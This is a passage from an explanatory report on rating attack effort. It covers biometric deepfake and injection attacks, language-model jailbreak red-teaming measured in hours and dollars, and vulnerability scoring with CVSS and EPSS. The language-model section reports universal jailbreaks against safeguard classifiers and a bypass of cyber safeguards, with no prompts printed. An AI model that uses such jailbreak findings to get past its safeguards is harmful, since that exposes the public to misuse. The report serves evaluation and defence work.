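A success rate describes only the fakes that evaluators tried. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) applies Common Criteria to biometric products. Its third part, ISO/IEC 19989-3, requires two kinds of test to address this limit.

Functional tests are statistical. Testers measure how often the product detects standard species of fake, which a certification body or a technical community can specify. If there are no standard species, the developer and the evaluator make their own fakes. The results show whether the detector performs as the developer specified. They can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that there are none.

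In penetration tests, evaluators search for weaknesses in the sensor or the software by varying the standard fakes and creating new ones. They score the effort needed for any attack that works and compare it with the level claimed for the product, as smart-card evaluators do. They don't estimate an error rate from these tests.

A product can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. ISO/IEC describes a "golden fake", one that reliably defeats a product with good detection rates. If an evaluator can make such a fake with no more effort than the product is supposed to withstand, the product fails. The functional test can still be correct, because a detector can catch 99 percent of standard silicone fingerprints and accept one unusual fake every time.

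Testers need hundreds of presentations to estimate a 1 percent error rate, but a penetration tester needs only a few to show that a golden fake works. ISO/IEC describes a very strict procedure in which evaluators try many fakes, retry the ones that got through, and count any that succeed again as successful attacks.

Evaluators have rated biometric attacks by effort for some time. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN, 2010) worked with a university group in Madrid on a Common Criteria document about attack potential for biometric devices. A later European project, BEAT, proposed a point scheme that includes access to the victim's biometric data and the attack's success rate. Including the success rate makes the score harder to interpret, because if an unreliable fake earns extra points, its total combines how hard it was to make with how often it fails. A laboratory that then reports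 success rates by effort level counts the success rate twice.

### Point tables for injection attacks

Presentation attacks had an international test standard years before injection attacks did. The European standards body CEN filled part of the gap with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, under which laboratories rate injection attacks on seven factors. The same seven factors appear in the proposal to turn it into an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), and in the first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (April 2025).

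The method comes from the smart-card scheme, so evaluators score the first attacker and the follower separately and add the two scores. The draft replaces "identification" with "discovery", because in biometrics "identification" already means finding one person among many. Its points are:

| Factor | Points for discovery / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, in working days | under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under three days 2/4, under seven days 3/6, under 25 days 6/8, over 25 days 10/10 |
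| Expertise | layperson 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | standard 0/0, specialised 2/4, bespoke 4/6, several kinds of bespoke 6/10 |
| Access to the product | easy 0/0, moderate 2/2, difficult 4/4 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | not needed or easy 0/0, moderate 4/4, difficult 8/8 |
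| Human scrutiny | none 0/0, overseen 2/3 |

The last two factors are specific to attacks on recognition systems. The first is how hard it is to get a usable sample of the victim. Faces and voices count as easy because attackers can collect them from the web or social networks. People can't keep their faces secret the way a manufacturer keeps a key secret, so a rating that treated a face as confidential would overstate the effort. An iris image that requires special equipment and the victim's full cooperation counts as difficult, which adds 16 points.

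The scrutiny factor covers whether a person watches the attempt. A trained operator who does a quick remote check adds 5 points in total. If an official stands next to the user and checks thoroughly, evaluators can call the attack "not practical", which overrides the points for every other factor. They can do the same if the attack would take too much time or need equipment too expensive for what the attacker could gain.

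Time reaches its maximum much sooner than it does for smart cards. An injection attack that takes more than 25 working days to devise already gets the top score, while a smart-card attack has to take more than four months. The draft also has different bands:

| Total points | Level of the attack | Highest AVA_VAN level the product can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | No rating | none |
| 10–19 | Basic | 1 |
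| 20–29 | Enhanced basic | 2 |
| 30–39 | Moderate or substantial | 3 |
| 40 or more | High | 4 or 5 |

A total of 25 limits a product to level 2 here, but a smart card with the same total could claim level 4.

### The pass rule

The draft offers three levels of evaluation, which determine how much work the laboratory does and which attacks the product has to resist.

| Evaluation level | Minimum work | Working attacks that fail the product |
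|---|---|---|
| Basic | Developer's own assessment, or two to three days in a laboratory | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | 25 person-days, with ten species and two injection methods | Up to 39 points |
| High | 30 person-days, with fifteen species and three injection methods | Any score, unless the attack is "not practical" |

If a working attack scores above the limit, the product still passes and the attack counts as a residual risk. A product could resist every attack by rejecting everyone, so to pass it must also admit genuine users about as reliably as its security target states. The laboratory must run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15 percent of them.

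The draft does not require a comparable figure for attackers. An attack counts once it has worked and the evaluator has repeated it at least once. An attack that works in 5 percent of attempts can therefore get the same score as one that works in 95 percent, although the difference matters to a bank that locks an account after three failures. In this respect the draft is less informative than ISO/IEC 30107-3, which provides for a success rate at each effort level.

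The missing rate also makes the result depend on how many attempts the laboratory makes. If an attack works 10 percent of the time, an evaluator who makes 20 independent attempts has a 61 percent chance of at least two successes. With 50 attempts, the chance is 97 percent. The draft doesn't specify how many times to try each fake, so one laboratory could fail a product that another would pass.

A product can also pass without anyone testing whether it recognises deepfakes. If evaluators can't inject data behind the camera within the time allowed, they don't have to make fakes. This may be acceptable to the buyer of a complete product, since an attacker would face the same barrier. But the certificate provides no evidence about the machine-learning component, which may become the only defence if someone later finds a way round the barrier. Evaluators can get that evidence by testing a version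 with the barrier switched off. They then add points for the access that a real attacker wouldn't have.

### Two deepfake attacks, scored

Two hypothetical attacks on an online service that checks identity by video need only public information, ordinary equipment and pictures from the web. The service is easy to access and nobody watches, so only time and expertise add points to their effort ratings.

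In the first attack, a proficient person needs just under a week to make a deepfake that the service accepts. A layperson can then repeat the attack in less than a day. In the second, an expert needs more than 25 working days, and someone repeating the attack must be proficient but needs less than a day.

| Factor | First attack: discovery / exploitation | Second attack: discovery / exploitation |
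|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 / 3 | 10 / 3 |
| Expertise | 2 / 0 | 5 / 2 |
| All other factors | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 8, no rating | 20, enhanced basic |

The first attack would make the product fail at every level, and the second only at the substantial and high levels. If an operator oversaw each session remotely, both scores would rise by 5 points. The first attack would then count as "basic", but the second would stay in its band.

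Only 3 and 5 of these points are for exploitation, so once both methods are available, the higher total means little extra protection for the service.

Under these rules, a deepfake that requires only time and skill can score at most 33 points, or 38 with an operator watching. A product at the substantial level has to resist every attack up to 39 points, so in principle it must resist all such attacks on people whose faces are online. But the laboratory has only 25 person-days for its work, including writing the security target and the report. It can't try attacks that take longer than that to devise, so it will miss many that the rule formally covers.

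### What the two measures leave out

An owner can't work out how many break-ins to expect from an effort score and a success rate, even if both are good. Suppose the worst species within some effort level succeeds in 2 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of getting in is about 6 percent with three attempts and 64 percent with fifty. ISO/IEC 30107-3 helps by requiring evaluators to describe what the system does after repeated failures. But the owner also needs to know how many people will try, and with how much effort. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites the publication's own market report, which forecasts more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. Even if that forecast is right, a particular bank can't work out from a worldwide total how many serious attempts to expect.

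Both measures also depend on which fakes the evaluators thought of. In fingerprint recognition, ISO/IEC estimates that one could easily define tens of thousands of species, or types of fake, by varying the age, thickness and moisture of today's materials as well as the materials themselves. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't apply to the next new material. Attackers may also invent a different kind of fake. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an attack on face recognition that uses a nineteenth-century illusion. A laboratory that had tested only photos, screens and masks would have neither a success rate nor an effort score for it.

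The international draft requires evaluators to use some species and injection methods that the security target doesn't list. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare for a known test, but the tests still cover only attacks the evaluators can think of.

Deepfakes are also getting easier to make, which lowers effort scores without any change in the product. Suppose a new tool let a proficient person devise the second attack in under a week and a layperson repeat it within a day. The attack's score would fall from 20 to 8, and a product evaluated at the basic level would now have to withstand it. David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta expects such changes and thinks that adjustable scores make the method "a little bit future proof", according to a sponsored post, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). He is right about the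 method, but new scores don't update certificates already issued.

### The standards in 2026

The international standard for injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still unfinished. The Serbian standards institute's listing shows that the comment period on the working draft closed in June 2025, and a year later ISO's website still listed the project at that stage. The 2024 proposal aimed for publication in July 2027. The weights and the pass rule could change before then, although the European Association for Biometrics expects the final version to keep a weighted score.

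In the meantime, laboratories use CEN/TS 18099, which Biometric Update described in July 2026 as the only formal specification in operation for testing resistance to injection attacks. CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard. Yambay recalls its limits as 39 points for level 2 and 49 for level 3. The level 2 limit matches the ISO/IEC draft, but the draft sets no upper limit for its highest level, so a result at that level under one document may not be valid under the other.

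European (ETSI) rules give providers of qualified trust services, such as legally recognised electronic signatures, until the end of 2026 to complete biometric tests, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching accuracy. *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026) reports that ShareID, an identity-verification company, obtained certification covering ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO/IEC 19989-3 and CEN/TS 18099.

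## Language-model safeguards measured in hours of expert work

People who test the safeguards of language models usually record the time an attack takes, whereas evaluators of biometric products use a table to convert an attack's time and skill into points. The companies that offer language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about making chemical weapons. Many also add classifiers, smaller models that block harmful questions and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests, so anyone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Companies and governments measure how hard a universal jailbreak is to find by counting the hours that a red team, a group of skilled testers, spends looking for one.

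### How hours compare with points

The hours correspond to elapsed time in the older schemes. Those schemes also count expertise, in a point table that lets skill offset time, whereas red-team organisers choose the testers first and then measure how long they need. The other three factors usually matter less, because anyone with a laptop and an account can attack a public model.

Measuring an attack's effort in hours preserves differences that can be lost when the time is converted to points. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that evaluates advanced models. In its tests, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, an expert needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break another's. Both times are under a day, so both would get 0 points for elapsed time under Common Criteria's general table and under ISO/SAE 21434.

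### Anthropic's tests in 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They invited 405 people to a closed round of testing. Anthropic then opened a second round to the public, described in its blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

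| | Closed round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Forbidden questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Estimated hours of work | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Top reward for a universal jailbreak | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

In the closed round, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best participant got answers to six. One report looked like a success, but they traced it to an error in the software around the classifiers and didn't count it. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a Common Criteria laboratory assessing the whole product would have counted it, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

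Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' reports. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious summary. The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The hours therefore apply to a stricter system than Anthropic could have offered to customers.

The public round's safeguards held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, another borderline, and the other two not universal. The rate is one success per 925 hours if all four count, or one per 3,700 if only the universal one does.

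Anthropic notes two ways the public round was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps.

A later version appears to have held up better than the one tested in the public round. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

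### Times from the UK AI Security Institute

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The ten-minute and seven-hour results come from two models released six months apart, and both concern biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. In the ten-minute case, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness. In the seven-hour case, the expert had to develop a new method, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

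The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends on the type of request as well as the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute says that developers may build some safeguards for only one category. A single figure for a model can therefore be off by a factor of 30 for a category that nobody measured.

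The 2026 results mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card.

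Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, predicts that the cyber safeguards will withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also includes interim results from the UK institute. The institute's testers had a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

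That warning applies more widely. If testers spend the first day building tools, part of the measured time is preparation, and they may be much faster on the next model.

### Other measures used in 2026

Anthropic also paid outsiders, through a public bounty, to attack an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, SC Media reported. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. Because the bounty used a different model, the 1,000 hours are indirect evidence about Fable 5.

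Within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken it and Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Researchers at Amazon also got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. The US government imposed export controls after learning of their report, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor because weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and says nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Even if Anthropic is right, the number of hours spent without finding a universal jailbreak was no guide to how the government should treat a narrower one.

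FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's closed round required all ten answers, so a method that produced only eight would have failed that round but met FAR.AI's threshold.

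The weakest of the four models, Grok 4.5, cost $58 to break across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. But the UK testers had broken GPT-5.6 within hours when they tested it before launch, and a few hours of an expert's time costs much less than $14,000. OpenAI's later fixes may explain the difference, but skilled people may also find methods that the toolkit misses. FAR.AI reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

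Developers still publish success rates too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase shows progress against the attacks in the set, but it doesn't measure how long someone would need to invent another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapted their methods to a defence could defeat many defences whose reported attack success rates had been near zero.

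### What hours without a success show

When a test ends without a success, statisticians call the result censored. The organisers learn that the first universal jailbreak takes longer than the test lasted, but not how much longer. The result holds only for those testers, with their tools and incentives. A larger reward might attract better testers, and earlier red teams didn't have the automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

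A simple model gives a lower limit. Suppose testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour. Then

P(no discovery in H hours) = exp(−rH)

If the rate were one discovery per 1,000 hours, a test of 3,000 hours would end without a discovery about 5 percent of the time, and a higher rate would make that result less likely. When a test of H hours ends without a discovery, the usual 95 percent lower limit on the average time per discovery is therefore H/3 hours.

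| Test without a universal jailbreak | Hours | Average time per discovery, 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's closed round, 2025 | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | 1,700 | 570 hours |
| Public bounty for Fable's safeguards, 2026 | 1,000 | 330 hours |

The limits fall because the later tests were shorter, so they are not evidence that the safeguards got weaker. All three results are also compatible with an average of a million hours. Even one success leaves a wide range, since the single universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of the public round is compatible with any average from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

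Under the same model, the UK institute's 40-fold difference between ten minutes and seven hours may be imprecise. If each time is one random draw, the true ratio of the averages could be anything from barely above 1 to about 1,600. The second language model was probably harder to break, but two observations are too few to estimate how much harder.

As with scripted attacks on servers, a low discovery rate offers limited protection when many people try. At one discovery per 1,000 hours, one person who tries for 40 hours has a 4 percent chance of success, but if a thousand people try for ten hours each, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

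The constant rate is unrealistic, partly because testers differ in skill. If the 183 participants in the closed round spent 3,000 hours in total, they averaged about 16 hours each. Suppose only five of them were skilled enough to have a real chance. Then the test included only about 80 hours of work by such people, and the lower limit for them drops from 1,000 hours to 27. This may help explain why crowds can fail for thousands of hours while the institute's experts succeed within a day, although the two groups tested different systems.

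Testers also learn, as Littlewood and colleagues expected of attackers in 1993. All four successes in the public round came in the last two of its seven days, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time if each success were equally likely to fall on any day. Learning could explain this, but so could the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day, which may have attracted stronger competitors.

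The assumption fails completely once someone shares a method, because others can then use it without searching for their own. The hours needed to find a universal jailbreak measure what the smart-card scheme calls identification. Exploitation takes very little effort almost by definition, because the same method works across requests.

Anthropic separates the two in a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. "Discoverability" covers how easily an attacker can obtain the method, and "ease of weaponization" covers the work that remains after that. Higher scores mean easier attacks, as with attack feasibility. But the scale adds these scores to two others, which rate how much the jailbreak helps an attacker and how many tasks it helps with. The total can rise because an attack became easier or because it became more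 harmful, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 rates ease and harm separately and combines them only in the final step.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, uses the new scale and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Someone may still have found one in the next band down.

### A safety case built on measured effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could get from hours to expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and it argues that the added risk stays below a threshold T. By a novice, they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument goes as follows:

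1. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and plots the requests each member has fulfilled against the hours spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Members of the main red team keep their accounts, but their recorded time goes up whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.
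4. The developer combines and extrapolates the curves to get E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. A model turns this time into expected harm per year, and the developer releases the assistant only if the added harm is below T.
6. Testing continues after release. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

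For step 5, Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. This is the earlier formula for expected attacks, multiplied by damage. The safeguards change only p(t):

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards. In words, an attacker facing safeguards reaches the same chance of success as one facing none, but E(r) later. The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

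In an invented example, attackers make five attempts a year, and an attacker who persists long enough has a 10 percent chance of success. Without safeguards, the attacker needs to make 60 requests, at one a day. The red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards for all 60 would add 30 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who persist that long | Successful attempts a year |
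|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 20% | 0.10 |

The safeguards cut the added risk from 0.15 to 0.05 successful attempts a year. But if 30 percent of attackers, rather than 20 percent, would persist for 90 days, the added risk doubles to 0.10, even though the red team's measurement is the same.

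### Which inputs are measured

Only one of the seven inputs comes mainly from the red team:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time to evade the safeguards, E(r) | Red-team tests, then extrapolation; experts adjust for illegal ways round a ban |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimate based on tests of the model's capabilities |
| Requests per day, Q | Expert estimate based on the same tests |
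| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year, a | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist, f(t) | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success, D | Expert judgement |

The model also assumes that attempts are independent, that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose all of them so that they overstate the risk.

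They model shared jailbreaks in a separate simulation, where a universal jailbreak appears at a chosen moment and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans, so a response within one month would be fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and note that the approach is hard to apply where a few requests or a few days are enough to cause great harm.

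The simulation assumes that releasing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This seems optimistic, because a widely shared method could attract people who would never have searched for one, which would shorten the three months.

Clymer and colleagues defend the model by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Like a written estimate of the chance of attack, it lets others challenge a developer's beliefs about attackers. It also shows the developer how new red-team results change the estimate. They advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details, and warn that combining pessimistic assumptions could burden companies with false alarms.

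The main problem is that the untested inputs can affect the harm estimate more than the measured one. If experts estimate five attempts a year and the true number is 50, the harm is ten times the estimate, however carefully the red team recorded its hours. Few people attempt harm on this scale, so developers have little data to correct the experts' estimates. The claim that the inputs err on the safe side doesn't help much, because the safety case's evidence for it is also expert assessment.

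A developer can avoid some of this by calculating how many attempts the threshold allows, as an owner can when deciding whether to buy a defence. In the example, each attempt on the safeguarded assistant adds 0.01 successful attempts. If the threshold were 0.2 a year, the risk would reach it at 20 attempts a year. Reviewers would still have to accept the estimates of persistence and success. If someone shared a jailbreak that reduced the evasion time to zero, each attempt would add 0.03, and seven attempts a year would be enough to pass the threshold.

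## Software flaws: ease-of-attack scores checked against recorded attacks

Attacks on ordinary software, unlike the large-scale misuse that Clymer and colleagues consider, are common enough for security companies to record them. Tens of thousands of software flaws become public every year, each with a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Most also get a score that partly reflects how easy they are to exploit, so researchers can use the recorded attacks to check whether attackers go after the flaws with the highest scores.

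### How CVSS scores ease of attack

Software flaws are usually scored with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and combines the impact of an attack with its exploitability. In version 3.1, exploitability is E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U, a formula that ISO/SAE 21434 adopts for one of its methods.

Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, list the weights:

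| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (V) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (C) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (P) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (U) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50 if the flaw lets an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component.

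Suppose anyone on the internet can take over a server by sending it one message, without an account or help from a user. Then E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value. Complete control of the server adds 5.87 for impact, and CVSS rounds the sum up to 9.8. If the attacker first needed an ordinary user account, E would fall to 2.84 and the base score to 8.8.

The formula has no term for elapsed time or equipment, and it covers expertise only through complexity. A flaw that takes an afternoon to turn into a working attack can therefore have the same E as one that takes three months.

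Version 4, released in November 2023, moved some preconditions, such as an unusual configuration, from attack complexity to a separate factor. It also replaced the formula with a lookup table based on experts' comparisons, so it no longer produces a separate number for exploitability. The main tests so far use version 3.

### Comparing the scores with recorded attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested whether software flaws with high CVSS scores are more often exploited in the wild. They borrowed their method from medicine, where doctors compare cancer patients with similar healthy people to find out whether smoking raises the risk. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite this paper and several others as evidence that CVSS is poor at separating exploited flaws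 from the rest.

Jacobs and colleagues help develop an alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes new EPSS scores every day. The original version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), used 16 variables. A company using it would have had to fix 1,091 flaws to cover as many exploited flaws as it would by fixing all 2,773 with a CVSS score of 7 or more.

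The third version uses 1,477 variables, including the vendor, the flaw's age, published attack code and the CVSS factors. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records, each showing exploitation of one flaw on one day, from mid-2016 to the end of 2022. The records came from sensors around the world and covered 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4 percent.

The researchers then compared rules for choosing which flaws to fix on 1 December 2022 by checking them against the attacks recorded over the next 30 days. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule would have fixed, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers tried to exploit. The row for a random choice is calculated from the researchers' other figures.

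| Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15% | 15% | about 4% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores (version 3) | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Attack needs no privileges | about 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Flaw lets attackers run their own code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| Metasploit contains an exploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

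The figures for CVSS are not quite consistent. Attackers exploited almost 8,000 flaws that month, so a rule that covers a third of them by fixing 28,000 should have an efficiency of about 9 percent. That would still be far below the efficiency of EPSS.

Whether an attack needs privileges, one of the four factors in E, is by itself hardly better than a random choice at predicting recorded attacks. The presence of an exploit in Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made attacks, is a far better predictor. This would make sense if most attackers reuse attacks that others developed. But the sensors mostly recognise attacks by known signatures, so they may also be better at detecting attacks that everyone can study.

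### What an EPSS score means

The sensors count every attempt, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. EPSS therefore forecasts whether attempts will occur, but not whether they will work. Effort ratings don't cover whether attempts will occur.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores of all the flaws in one laptop or company to get the probability that attackers will exploit at least one of them. This goes too far, because a score of 30 percent means a 30 percent chance that a sensor somewhere will detect an attempt, and the chance that attackers will target a particular laptop may be tiny.

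They also report a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, of 0.016, which they call very low. Exploited flaws are so rare, however, that giving every flaw a probability of 4 percent would score about 0.04. EPSS does clearly better, but much of its low error comes from the many flaws that nobody attacks.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, a 2025 post by Empirical Security, the company that now builds the model, compares EPSS with the rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS. That rule meant fixing 50.7 percent of flaws, with a coverage of 74.6 percent and an efficiency of about 6 percent. With EPSS, companies could get about the same coverage by fixing 6 percent of flaws, with an efficiency of 47 percent.

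The latest version of EPSS, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, on a scale where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

Outsiders can't repeat these tests because FIRST doesn't share the model or its data, as Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) note in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. The developers also test the model on the same kind of sensor records they trained it on. The improvement may be real, but a test against a different record is more convincing.

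### A test against the US government's list

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, checked CVSS and EPSS (version 4) scores against the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which the FDA tells device makers to consult. They reconstructed both scores for each flaw as they stood 30 days after its publication, took the top 5 percent of flaws by each score, and counted how many of those entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

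| Flaws published | Number picked by each score | Later listed | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

CVSS did better than chance, but most of its list depended on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored 9.8 and only 1,678 of them fit on the list, so they took the earliest ones. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have found only 9 of the 40, so EPSS was clearly ahead in 2025. In the 2026 group, CVSS could have found anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on the choice, so the result doesn't show which score did better.

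Ties at 9.8 are common because every flaw like the one in the server example gets that score. The wide "high" band in ISO/SAE 21434 also produces ties. When many attacks share the top rating, a company that can't deal with all of them needs another way to choose among them.

Both scores missed more than half of the flaws that the government later listed. The test also left out 92 flaws from 2025 that were already in the catalogue by day 30 and were probably among the most urgent. With scores from day 7 instead, EPSS found 23 of 60 and CVSS found 14.

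### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

The government's catalogue is itself incomplete. In December 2024 it contained 1,228 flaws, about 0.5 percent of those published, partly because it covers only flaws that matter to government systems or critical infrastructure and have a known remedy. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, propose estimating what is missing from such lists. They calculate the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw from its past EPSS scores:

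LEV ≥ 1 − ∏ (1 − EPSSᵢ × wᵢ/30)

LEV stands for "likely exploited vulnerability". EPSSᵢ is the score at the start of each 30-day window, and wᵢ is the window's length in days, which is below 30 only for the last one. A flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but over 20 windows its LEV reached 0.70. The method gives an expected 39,925 exploited flaws among the 273,979 in the data, though Mell and Spring warn that the older scores behind this figure are less accurate. They say the method's margin of error is unknown and have asked companies for data to test it.

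They present the result as a lower limit, because past attacks make further ones more likely and EPSS doesn't use the sensors' past sightings as an input. But the result could also be too high. Suppose 100 flaws each have a score of 5 percent every month for 20 months. If attackers choose five of the flaws at random each month, about 64 will have been attacked by the end, as the formula predicts. If they attack the same five every month, the scores are just as accurate, but only five flaws will have been attacked.

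Real attacks are persistent. In the data that Jacobs and colleagues used, the average exploited flaw was attacked on more than 500 days. A flaw that has not been attacked so far is therefore probably safer than its score suggests, and LEV may be too high for many flaws. Companies can still use LEV to decide which unlisted flaws to investigate.

### How far raters agree

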